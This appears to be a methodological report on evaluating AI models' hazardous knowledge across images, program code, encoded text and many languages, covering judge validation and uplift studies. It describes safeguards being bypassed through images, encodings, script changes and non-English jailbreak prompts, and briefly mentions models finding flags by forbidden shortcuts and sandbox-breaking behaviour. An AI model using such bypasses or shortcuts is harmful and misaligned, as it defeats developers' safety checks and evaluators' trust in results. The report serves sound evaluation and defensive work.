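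Between 83% and 93% of each model's errors came from misreading the image, and at most 6.4% came from misapplying a scientific principle. The first group includes misunderstanding the conventions of a plot or map, which accounted for 14% to 22% of errors and is partly a lack of knowledge, so the 83% to 93% range overstates how many errors were purely visual. The boundaries between categories are approximate because a language model sorted the errors.

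Some models answered from general knowledge instead of reading the image. Asked which features on a plasmid map were at least 600 DNA letters long, one model named a feature because that type is usually long enough, without measuring it on the map. In a test with more typical images, answering this way could produce correct answers and make the model seem better at reading images than it is.

Lau and colleagues then let the models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, and Kimi K3's from 20.9% to 64.2%. The team concludes that the models already had much of the necessary knowledge but could not apply it by looking at the images directly. That is probably right, but the models also processed between 10 and 432 times as much text per attempt, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. The description version of the four-way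 test would avoid this problem. Scores also depended on the agent program, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 49.1% in one and 40.4% in another.

Newer models are more dependable on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave each model tools and required a correct answer in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon met this standard on 64% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 45%. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once. These two models would therefore look about equal in a catalogue that records what a model can do at its best, but GPT-6 Astra would be more useful to a laboratory that needs the right answer every time.

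A small visual error can lead to a wrong answer. In one task, models had to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel. The spot lay between 40 and 50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the spot at about 48.7 and the printed label beside it at about 53. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times and still answered 50 to 70, apparently because it used the label's position instead of the spot's.

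Tools are also cheap. With tools, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% for about six cents per task, so a hazardous-knowledge test that gives the model only a single look at each image could badly underestimate what an ordinary user can get from it.

### What developers report

Anthropic reports scores on the image-based virology test of 45% for Claude Sonnet 5, 47% for Opus 4.8, 50% for Opus 4.7 and 56% for Mythos 5, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. Differences of two or three points mean little on a test with about 300 questions. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Opus 5 did marginally better on virology than Mythos 5, which previously held the record among Anthropic's models.

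Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable. All these models score at least twice that average, so the threshold no longer separates them. The scores also combine questions with and without images. If the mix matches the one Reflection describes, the text questions could contribute at most 38 of Mythos 5's 56 points, so the model must have answered at least 29% of the image questions correctly, and possibly much more. Reporting the two groups separately would show the actual figure, and running the four versions would show whether the remaining errors come from misreading the images or from lacking the knowledge.

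Developers mostly test figure reading as a general ability. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 includes two chart-reading tests, ChartMuseum and CharXiv Reasoning, in its capabilities chapter, not among the biological hazards. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 can extract precise numbers from detailed scientific illustrations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Some developers' biology evaluations have used FigQA, a set of questions about interpreting figures. FigQA is part of LAB-Bench, which Ho and Berg already considered largely saturated in June 2025. The low single-look scores on *VIALS* a year later suggest that good results on published figures may not carry over to raw laboratory images.

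### Refusals when part of the request is an image

A model may refuse a written request but respond to the same request when part of it is in an image. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 400 English prompts that are dangerous only when the model combines the text with the picture, such as a question about whether to drink "this" beside a photograph of bleach. The prompts cover 40 hazards, mainly crime and self-harm, and need no specialist knowledge.

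Of the ten models tested in August 2024, the three commercial ones gave unsafe responses to at most 1% of the prompts, and the seven open ones to between 2.5% and 14%. On average, another 28.5% of the open models' responses were "safe by accident". For example, when a user said they planned to eat the dishwasher tablets in a picture, one model replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat.

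Röttger and colleagues also rewrote every prompt as text alone and gave both forms to two models.

| Model | Form | Unsafe (%) | Safe by accident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.6 | Image and text | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| MiniCPM-2.6 | Text alone | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | Image and text | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | Text alone | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Images made MiniCPM less safe. They also made it harder to assess, because it misunderstood more of the prompts. GPT-4o was equally safe in both forms but misunderstood more prompts when it had to use the picture.

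Native speakers translated the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Russian and Spanish. The researchers tested the same two models on 200 of them in each language. GPT-4o gave no unsafe responses in any language. MiniCPM's unsafe rate was 3% in English and averaged about 8% in the other languages, mostly because of Hindi, where it was 36.5%. The other nine averaged under 5%. In Hindi, MiniCPM often began its reply with "yes". Another 56% of its Hindi responses were safe only by accident, so it recognised the danger in 7.5% of cases.

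These models are now old, and newer ones do better on such tests. Scores on OpenAI's tests of harmful requests with images "remain saturated" for GPT-5.5, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. Near-perfect scores on a developer's own prompts cannot show how a model would respond to a technical question about a laboratory photograph.

Safeguards can also block harmless image questions. Lau and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 on *VIALS* because its safeguards blocked most of the requests. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An evaluator who uses the public product could therefore record Opus 5's answers as Fable's. Evaluators need to note which model answered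 each item, as well as any refusals in each of the four versions.

There is less evidence on audio. *RedVox*, for example, measures whether speech models respond safely but doesn't test their knowledge. The four versions would also work for audio, with a recording in place of the photograph. A technician recognises the rattle of an unbalanced centrifuge at once, and an evaluator could compare a model's answer to a recording of the rattle with its answer to a written description.

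## Program code and encoded text

Program code can be the subject of a hazardous-knowledge evaluation, as when a model has to find a flaw in a program or write one that works. Code can also be a wrapper around a question that would mean the same in plain English. Other wrappers change the characters of a question by a fixed rule, so the model has to decode the text before it can answer. A model that can't write a working program probably lacks a skill, but one that fails a wrapped question may simply have been unable to read it.

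### Choosing an answer and writing a program

Suppose a test covers calculating the number of days between two dates. A multiple-choice question might ask which of four years is a leap year. To write a program that does this calculation, a model has to account for leap years without being reminded, handle months of different lengths, run the code and fix any errors.

Practical security tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) may require a model to analyse a compiled program or exploit a weakness to find a hidden string, called a flag. But WMDP's questions about code only require the model to pick an answer.

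*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in one field, the security of encryption on small connected devices. Eleven models answered 209 multiple-choice questions and attempted 41 programming tasks, and a program ran their code against 572 test cases. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Programming tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 98.6 | 92.7 |
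| GPT-5.6-Luna | 97.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.1 | 95.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 85.6 | 41.5 |

Across all 11 models, multiple-choice and programming scores have a correlation of about 0.81, so multiple choice separates strong models from weak ones. However, it is a poor measure of how much a model can do. MiniMax-M2.5 got only four more questions right than Llama 4 Maverick but solved ten more programming tasks.

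The programming scores probably understate what the models can do, since each model had one attempt and no tools. The five best models failed 19 times in total, most often for breaking a rule of the task, such as using a ready-made function they were supposed to write themselves, which would not matter to someone who only wanted working code.

Removing the answer options lowers scores sharply even when the facts tested stay the same. For *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,996 questions based on capture-the-flag contests for human players. GPT-4o answered 87.8% correctly with options and 50.7% without them. An LLM judge accepted an open answer only if it would have worked without changes. Five student players also fell from 63% to 33% on a sample of the questions, so the drop is not unique to language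 models.

In execution logs from real challenges, models also failed because a software library was missing or because they could not debug their own scripts. When Ji and colleagues gave the models better tools and reference material, they solved 73 challenges in one set of 100, up from 39. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that adding an agent program makes more difference than moving to the next generation of model. Scores on practical challenges therefore reflect both the model and its tools.

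Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares WMDP with practical tasks. These included Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from past contests, and each model had ten attempts at every challenge. Meta also used ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. For these, it described the weaknesses in advance and supplied the result of any step the model failed so that it could try the next one.

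| Model | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | Cybench challenges solved | Average share of guided steps completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 of 40 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 of 40 | 53.7 |
| Code World Model | 63.6 | 10 of 40 | 41.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 of 40 | 41.9 |

The model with the best WMDP score solved the fewest Cybench challenges and the model with the worst score solved the most, but they differed by only four challenges, which could be chance. Results on the guided steps followed the WMDP scores much more closely, although no model broke into any of the ten machines completely. The WMDP questions may measure the knowledge needed for single steps, while Cybench also requires a model to work out their sequence, but four models are too few to confirm this.

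Practical tests can also show where a model gets stuck. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the exploitation of 41 flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into 16 measurable stages. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and crashed the program. In the main set-up, only GPT-5.5 got past V8's internal barrier and took control of the program's execution, and only for one flaw. A test that counted a crash as success would have made the models look much more capable.

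Such results go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, task length would nearly triple in seven months. AISI has repeatedly had to make its tests harder, moving from chat questions to capture-the-flag challenges and then to multi-step simulated attacks, as its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes.

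Scores on practical tasks can be too high as well as too low, because a model may find the flag by a forbidden shortcut. AISI's staff read the transcripts to check for this.

Many public security benchmarks still consist mostly of knowledge questions. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight such benchmarks and found that four were more than 95% knowledge questions. One of those four, SecBench, has 2,730 public multiple-choice questions. Only 661 are in English, so it could be useful to evaluators who want security questions in another language.

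The audit also found that a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores across 23 tasks. Another set of questions may therefore add little new information. Scoring mistakes can matter far more. One benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered and lowered its score by 85.9 points.

### How decoding limits a score

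A wrapped question has two steps: the model recovers the plain text and then answers it. If a test uses four-option items, the expected score is:

score = d × a + (1 − d)/4

Here d is the share of items the model decodes correctly, and a is its accuracy on the same items in plain text. The last term covers the items it cannot decode, where it guesses. Suppose a model decodes 60% of the items and is 80% accurate in plain text. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4/4, or 58%.

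The score is 22 points lower with no loss of knowledge, so a low score on encoded or translated questions may only mean that the model could not read them.

Correcting both scores for chance simplifies the formula, because the encoded score is then d times the plain-text score. In the example, the corrected scores are 0.73 for plain text and 0.44 for encoded text, a ratio of 60%. An evaluator who has both corrected scores can therefore estimate d by dividing the encoded score by the plain-text score.

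The gap closes as decoding improves. If the next version of the model knows the same facts but decodes 95% of the items, its score rises from 58% to about 77%. A finding that a model could not answer encoded questions therefore may not apply to a later model that decodes better, even if that model has learned no new biology or chemistry.

The formula depends on several assumptions that may not hold:

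- The model either decodes an item or fails completely. In practice, it may recover enough words to answer, or miss one digit that changes the answer.
- It guesses at random when it can't decode the question. If it leaves those items blank instead, the score in the example falls to 48%. If the options are in plain text, it may do better than chance by picking the most plausible one.
- Decoding is equally likely to succeed on easy and hard items. Long questions full of technical terms may be harder both to decode and to answer.
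- Decoding does not use up attention or reasoning that the model needs for the answer.

### How accurately models read transformed text

Researchers have tested how well models decode ordinary words, school questions and other harmless text. The results vary widely with the model, the transformation and the amount of reasoning allowed.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions one letter at a time, without marking word boundaries. The table shows results on a set of easy science questions. The last column is the value of d that the formula implies.

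| Model | Plain text (%) | Letter by letter (%) | Implied share decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 0.44 |

Most of the difference between Llama and the other two models in the middle column comes from how well the models read the text. An evaluator who saw only that column would wrongly conclude that Llama knew far less science than the others.

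The models appear to rebuild whole words internally before using them. When Yang and colleagues removed the rebuilt words from the early layers, accuracy fell sharply. But they detected fewer rebuilt words in Qwen's internal activity than in Llama's, even though Qwen answered much better. So evaluators would do better to measure decoding from a model's answers than from its internal activity.

Reasoning models do much better than earlier models on some tasks. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct a text from a record of someone's keystrokes, including deletions. GPT-4 never succeeded, while GPT-5 succeeded every time. A developer that had tested only GPT-4 would have had no sign that its successor could read this format.

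The same study shows why an evaluator should record near misses. When encoding and decoding text with classical ciphers, GPT-5 produced exactly the right text only 40% of the time. But its output was on average 96% similar to the correct text, or about four character errors in every 100. A person could usually read such a text, so counting only exact matches as decoded would make d far too low. However, if a question depends on a number or a chemical formula, one wrong character could make the answer wrong.

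Accuracy on these tasks also depends on reasoning effort. o4-mini was exactly right 14% of the time at low effort and 38% at high effort, which used about seven times as many tokens. But *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes more accurately without reasoning (95.2%) than with it (88.6%).

Success on short strings may not carry over to long questions. Several models in *SyntaxBench* were nearly perfect at saying whether a word contained a given letter, but the best model was right only 6.75% of the time when copying out the passage between two character positions in a text of several hundred words. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) sensibly tests texts of up to 100 characters separately from texts of about 300.

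Current models have little trouble with standard computer encodings. In *Base64Bench*, an earlier test without reasoning or tools, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was exactly right 75.9% of the time. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) found that three small current models each recovered at least 86 of 87 plainly encoded messages in one format and 53 of 56 in another. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly. A model that can run code can decode a standard format with a short program, so its own ability to read the encoding hardly matters.

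Models do much worse when they aren't given the encoding rule. *Rashid* (2026) replaced the letters of harmless texts in several languages and asked a model to recover the originals. The model failed and consistently guessed that encoded Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts were in English. For a test in that form, d would be close to zero.

### Testing harmless items first

People have used encodings to get around models' refusals, so an evaluator may want to know whether a hazard test should include encoded questions. Measuring how well a model decodes harmless questions first shows whether such a test could produce a meaningful result, and avoids needlessly creating encoded versions of dangerous questions.

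The harmless items should resemble the hazard items in length, layout and vocabulary. Ordinary questions about cell biology or school chemistry are better than trivia because they contain technical terms and numbers. The evaluator gives the model each harmless item in plain text and in encoded form, and separately asks it to write out the decoded text. The model should have the same reasoning effort and tools for both versions.

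If d is very low, the hazard test is not worth running. If d is 0.1, a model with a plain-text accuracy of 80% would score 30.5% on encoded items, while random guessing would score 25%. On a test of 100 items, chance alone often produces a difference that large. The evaluator should record that the model could not read the format, along with the date, the reasoning effort and the tools, and measure d again for the next model.

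If d is high, a model will usually score nearly the same on an encoded test as on the plain one, because it decodes the question and then draws on the same facts. The encoded test is more useful for a model that has undergone unlearning, since Skow and colleagues found that changing only the script of a question could make removed facts accessible again. If such a model scores 31% in plain text and decodes 90% of harmless items, the formula predicts an encoded score of about 30%. A score of 45% on a large test would suggest that the encoded questions elicited knowledge that the plain ones did not.

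Safety filters can distort these measurements because some react to encoded text even when it is harmless. The programming blog Invent with Python (2026) describes an encoded message that only asked the model to call the writer by a certain name. An OpenAI model decoded it and replied correctly, while a Claude filter blocked it. Counting that block as a decoding failure would make d too low.

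## Grading answers and measuring uplift in many languages

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer in any language, but grading a free-form answer requires knowledge of both the language and the subject. Human specialists and LLM judges can use a rubric that specifies what an answer must contain for each score.

Suppose evaluators ask a model how to revive dried baker's yeast. A good answer is to stir it into lukewarm water and wait for it to foam. A grader who knows the language poorly may pass a fluent answer that uses boiling water, which kills yeast, and fail a correct one with clumsy grammar. If the response opens with "I can't advise on microbiology" but then gives the instructions, the grader may record a refusal.

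Human specialists are only a partial solution because few people know, for example, both virology and Telugu. An evaluator may have to choose between a virologist who reads the answers in machine translation and a Telugu speaker who can't check the science. Translation can also hide a mistake in an answer or add one.

### The joint testing exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes, has tested LLM judges in more languages than most researchers can cover. Its second joint exercise examined how well models' safeguards work outside English and whether an LLM judge can assess them. The network described the exercise in two documents with almost identical titles but different contents. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) is a short summary for a meeting in Paris, and *Improving Methodologies for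 LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* is the full evaluation report that followed.

The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. With English, that made ten languages. The prompts covered five categories of harm: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. A full set had 699 prompts, but the Cantonese and Farsi teams used only part of it. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered the prompts. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and fluent speakers then graded the same responses.

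Human graders judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, especially outside English. Korea's team found 127 cases in which the English and Korean responses differed in substance and an attack worked in only one language. In 98 of these cases, the attack worked only in Korean.

The judge and the human graders disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Swahili, they disagreed in no more than 5% of cases. There is far more text in Japanese than in Swahili, so a shortage of training text can't fully explain the disagreement. The Farsi rate is also not fully comparable with the others, because the Farsi set had no jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement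 in every non-English language where the institutes used them.

These figures come from the full report. The February summary gives no disagreement rates. It names Telugu and Farsi as examples, while the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) names Japanese and Telugu.

The UK's institute had Mistral Large attempt the 40 Cybench cybersecurity challenges ten times each in English and Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. The model also answered 13,000 prompts from a French test ten times each. Only the summary describes the cybersecurity runs, and it doesn't give scores by language, so it doesn't show whether Korean instructions made the model better or worse at hacking.

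Most disagreements about the safeguard tests arose because an opening warning led the judge to accept a response in which the model went on to give harmful help. The judge also missed refusals. In Farsi, it missed even explicit ones unless they came at the start, but Farsi responses often explained first and declined later, perhaps because a blunt refusal would seem rude. In Swahili, it recorded no refusal for a response that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

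The judge could also be too literal. In Malay, it had to check whether a response revealed the term "backpropagation", and it did not flag a response that described related ideas without using the word.

Poor knowledge of a language explains only some of these errors. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. In one of these answers, it gave step-by-step instructions for a deceptive advertising campaign, followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the response. Evaluators should therefore record the language of both the question and the answer.

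The human grades were imperfect too. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds when they looked at a response again. One person graded all the Telugu responses. The graders could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

In the third exercise, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet. They gave two AI agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Keeping the verdicts off the main sheet may have raised the disagreement rates, but the material was also harder to judge because the judges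 had to follow a series of actions.

Both judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin both were stricter. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's leniency in English and apply the same correction to every language. The exercise also included Cybench, but there the researchers varied settings such as the model's tools and the randomness of its answers, not the language.

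All these grades concern safe behaviour, but a hazardous-knowledge evaluation must determine whether an answer is correct. A judge can do this more easily when the answer is short and known in advance. In two of the experiments with invented authors, LLM judges matched human reviewers 89% and 95% of the time. Advice on a failed experiment can be correct in many ways, so judges and reviewers may agree less often on such answers.

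### Validating a judge in each language

The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare judges with human graders on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics and calculating how well the graders agree. In a multilingual test, each language needs its own sample, and the procedure could look like this:

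1. Draw about 200 responses per language, covering every model tested. If passes, failures or refusals are rare, add more of them and adjust for this when calculating the overall rates.
2. Have two people who know the language and the subject grade each response independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. A third person settles disagreements.
3. Calculate how well the two people agree with each other and how well the judge agrees with the final human grades.
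4. Compare the results with a threshold chosen in advance.
5. Report the results for each language separately, including how many correct answers the judge failed and how many wrong ones it passed.

The percentage of matching grades can be misleading when nearly all responses deserve the same grade. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

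A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Japan's team published enough detail from the second exercise to calculate kappa for 400 Japanese responses from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses, by human grades | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, by human grades | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 67 | 150 |
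| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa for acceptability | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge agreed with the human graders more often on Model 2, but it missed a larger share of that model's unacceptable responses. Model 2 gave so few unacceptable responses that accepting every response would have matched the human grades 92.5% of the time. The judge looks useful for a first screening because it never rejected a response that the human graders accepted. However, the graders could see its verdicts, so blind grading might have revealed some false alarms.

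The right threshold depends on how the developer will use the results. One reasonable rule would be to accept a judge only if its kappa is at least 0.7 and close to the kappa between the two human graders. The judge in the table would fail this rule on both models. If the human graders agree poorly with each other, the rubric probably needs revising before anyone faults the judge. Samples also have to be large enough. With 200 responses, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points.

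When a judge fails in one language, people can grade the responses in that language instead. The evaluator can also rewrite the judge's instructions, but then has to validate them on new responses, since the old sample helped to shape them. NAAIMES mentions another option, prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of this method, the evaluator measures the judge's average error on the human-graded sample and uses it to correct the judge's score on the full test.

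### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a. The judge wrongly fails a share m of its correct answers and wrongly passes a share f of its incorrect ones. The score the judge reports is then:

score = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

The table uses invented numbers for one model in English and two possible cases in Swahili.

| | English | Swahili, case 1 | Swahili, case 2 |
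|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (%) | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Correct answers failed (%) | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers passed (%) | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Score from the judge (%) | 59 | 52 | 60 |

In case 1, the model's answers are as accurate in Swahili as in English, but the judge fails many correct answers that are awkwardly worded, which creates a seven-point gap in the scores. In case 2, the model's answers are less accurate in Swahili, but the judge passes so many fluent wrong answers that the gap disappears from the scores.

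An evaluator who has measured m and f can reverse the calculation:

a = (score − f) / (1 − m − f)

For case 2, this gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.70, or 50%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of m and f, so a small validation sample can leave the corrected score quite uncertain.

Seah and colleagues' results include a real distortion of this kind. On tasks in which the user openly asked for something harmful, human graders found that one agent behaved safely 33% of the time in English and 27% in Japanese. A judge put these figures at 53% and 33%. It was too lenient in both languages but much more so in English, which tripled the gap from about 6 points to 19. The two judges also graded the agents' behaviour differently in Farsi and English in 5% and 15% of the cases where the human grades for the two languages were similar.

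### Uplift and the language of the baseline

Uplift depends on what a person could have done without the model, which varies with the languages they read. A mediocre answer in Swahili could help someone who reads only Swahili more than a good answer in English helps an English speaker, who can already find much of the same information online.

A 2024 essay in TIME argued that models may be a bigger improvement over search engines for people who don't read English, even when they give the same answers. Studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had found that models were no better than search engines at providing information relevant to biological weapons, but the essay points out that researchers had barely tested this outside English. People who don't read English would have to search in their own language, or translate their questions and the results and risk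 losing some of the meaning. With a model, they can ask a question and get the answer directly in their own language. The essay does not suggest that models give more dangerous answers in other languages.

The point about the baseline is sound, but the essay offers no measurements. Its conclusion that AI makes such people as capable as fluent English speakers also goes too far, because models still do worse in many languages, such as Igbo.

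The argument against a separate baseline is that people who can use a language model can presumably also use a translator, so a baseline limited to pages in their own language would be too low. A web browser can translate a whole page in seconds, and machine translation preserves most of the content of scientific articles. However, a translator won't help them choose English search terms or judge which results to trust. A model can help with both, but it can do the same for English speakers, so only part of this help is specific to language.

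Invented scores for a harmless task, such as planning how to make cheese, show how much depends on the choice of baseline.

| Participants | Tools without the model | Score without the model | Score with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | Search engine | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Swahili speakers | Search in Swahili only | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Swahili speakers | Search and translation tools | 42 | 50 | 8 |

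The model helps Swahili speakers about twice as much as English speakers under one baseline and less under the other. A study could include both baselines and see which is closer to what people do on their own. It would have to restrict the translation tool, though, because many translation tools are now language models. Control participants who could ask theirs for advice would get the help the study is meant to measure.

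### How control groups work

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build control groups on a large scale. The researchers recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, and divided the participants for each field into three groups. Experts assessed the written plans, which nobody carried out.

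| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan with a search engine | Revise the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plan with a search engine | Does not take part |
| Treatment only | Plan with the model | Does not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, which the researchers measured by comparing the treatment-only group's work with the other two groups' first-day work. Revisionist uplift is the model's help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's work on the two days. The crossover group also had more time and practice by the second day, and no group revised its plans without the model, so the second comparison can't separate those effects from the model's help.

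At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. Another expert joined when two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a measure rose by at least 10% of its range and the rise was statistically significant. Both kinds of uplift had to meet this standard, which reduces the risk that extra practice alone produces a positive result. Both kinds met it only in the radiological field. After the developer added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

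The eligibility rules cover coursework and experience but not language, and the main results compare the four fields. A study on this scale could therefore show uplift among its participants overall without showing whether people who read little English gained more.

Repeating the design in Spanish would take roughly 130 more participants per field, plus experts who can grade in Spanish. Half of the control-only group could search only in Spanish while the other half also used translation tools, but each half would need enough people for a reliable comparison.

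Grading in another language may cause fewer problems in an uplift study than in a knowledge test. If Spanish-speaking experts mark every plan five points too low, the error disappears when researchers subtract the control group's average score from that of the group that used the model. But if the experts favour fluent writing, they will probably overrate the plans written with the model, and the subtraction won't remove that error.

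## Choosing which languages and formats to test

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model in 20 languages and four formats (prose, specialist notation, images and program code), using three ways of eliciting answers (a direct question, worked examples, and reasoning before the answer). That makes 240 combinations, and with 200 items in each, the full test has 48,000 items. If questions and answers can be in different languages, there are 400 language pairings and the total rises to 960,000 items.

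Evaluators won't test every language and format, so they need a rule for what to leave out. They should write it down before they see any results, or they could stop adding languages as soon as the results look good. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) found that researchers running multilingual studies usually don't state how or why they chose their languages. Often the reason is that data was available. Even in their second joint exercise, which aimed for a mix of high- and low-resource languages, the safety institutes used languages in which they had fluent speakers. That is sensible because someone has to check the answers, but the results may not hold for other languages.

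### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The most detailed guidance for hazardous-knowledge evaluations comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a July 2026 brief, the Forum reports that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English. Most multilingual safety evaluations cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

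The forum gives three reasons to test more widely. Attackers don't all work in English, safeguards may weaken in other languages, and some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages. It also points out that a failure could come from the model or from the filters around it, so evaluators need to test the model and the finished product separately.

Since full testing in every language is impossible, the forum suggests three tiers.

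| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages | Full capability testing |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic capability testing |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety standard and targeted research |

Developers would choose the first tier by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. The forum wants tests of whether someone can bypass a model's safeguards to cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

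The forum warns against relying only on machine-translated English tests. It recommends that specialists who are native speakers write and review questions, and that evaluations include images, such as a photograph of laboratory notes in the language being tested. Local conditions also matter, because the same answer could be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

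Test sets should stay private and be updated regularly in case questions leak into training data. The forum wants developers to report results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of as one overall score. The report should also show how often graders disagreed. Developers would validate LLM judges separately in each language and measure uplift against what a person could find by searching in that language.

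This guidance represents the views of the companies whose models are being tested. Much of it would make their work harder, which is a point in its favour, but the forum leaves open the most expensive decisions, including how many languages belong in the first tier, how to weigh the criteria, and what result should delay a release. Private test sets also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's choices. The forum proposes standard disclosures about methods and overall results, and sees government safety institutes as natural partners because they can bring together local specialists and provide secure facilities.

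### Random and risk-based selection

Random selection is the easiest rule to defend, because the evaluator can calculate how likely it is to miss a problem. Take the 174 language-script pairs in Skow and colleagues' study, and suppose that a model reveals knowledge missing from its English results in 17 of them. If an evaluator tests ten pairs at random, the chance of missing all 17 is:

(157/174) × (156/173) × … × (148/165) ≈ 0.35

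Suppose 17 of 174 language-format pairs have a gap, and an evaluator tests 10 pairs chosen at random. The first pair has a 157 in 174 chance of having no gap. If it has none, the second has a 156 in 173 chance, and so on. The evaluator would therefore find no gap about 35% of the time. To bring that below 5%, they would have to test 27 pairs.

| Pairs with a gap | Chance that ten random tests miss them all |
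|---|---|
| 1 of 174 | 94% |
| 5 of 174 | 74% |
| 17 of 174 | 35% |

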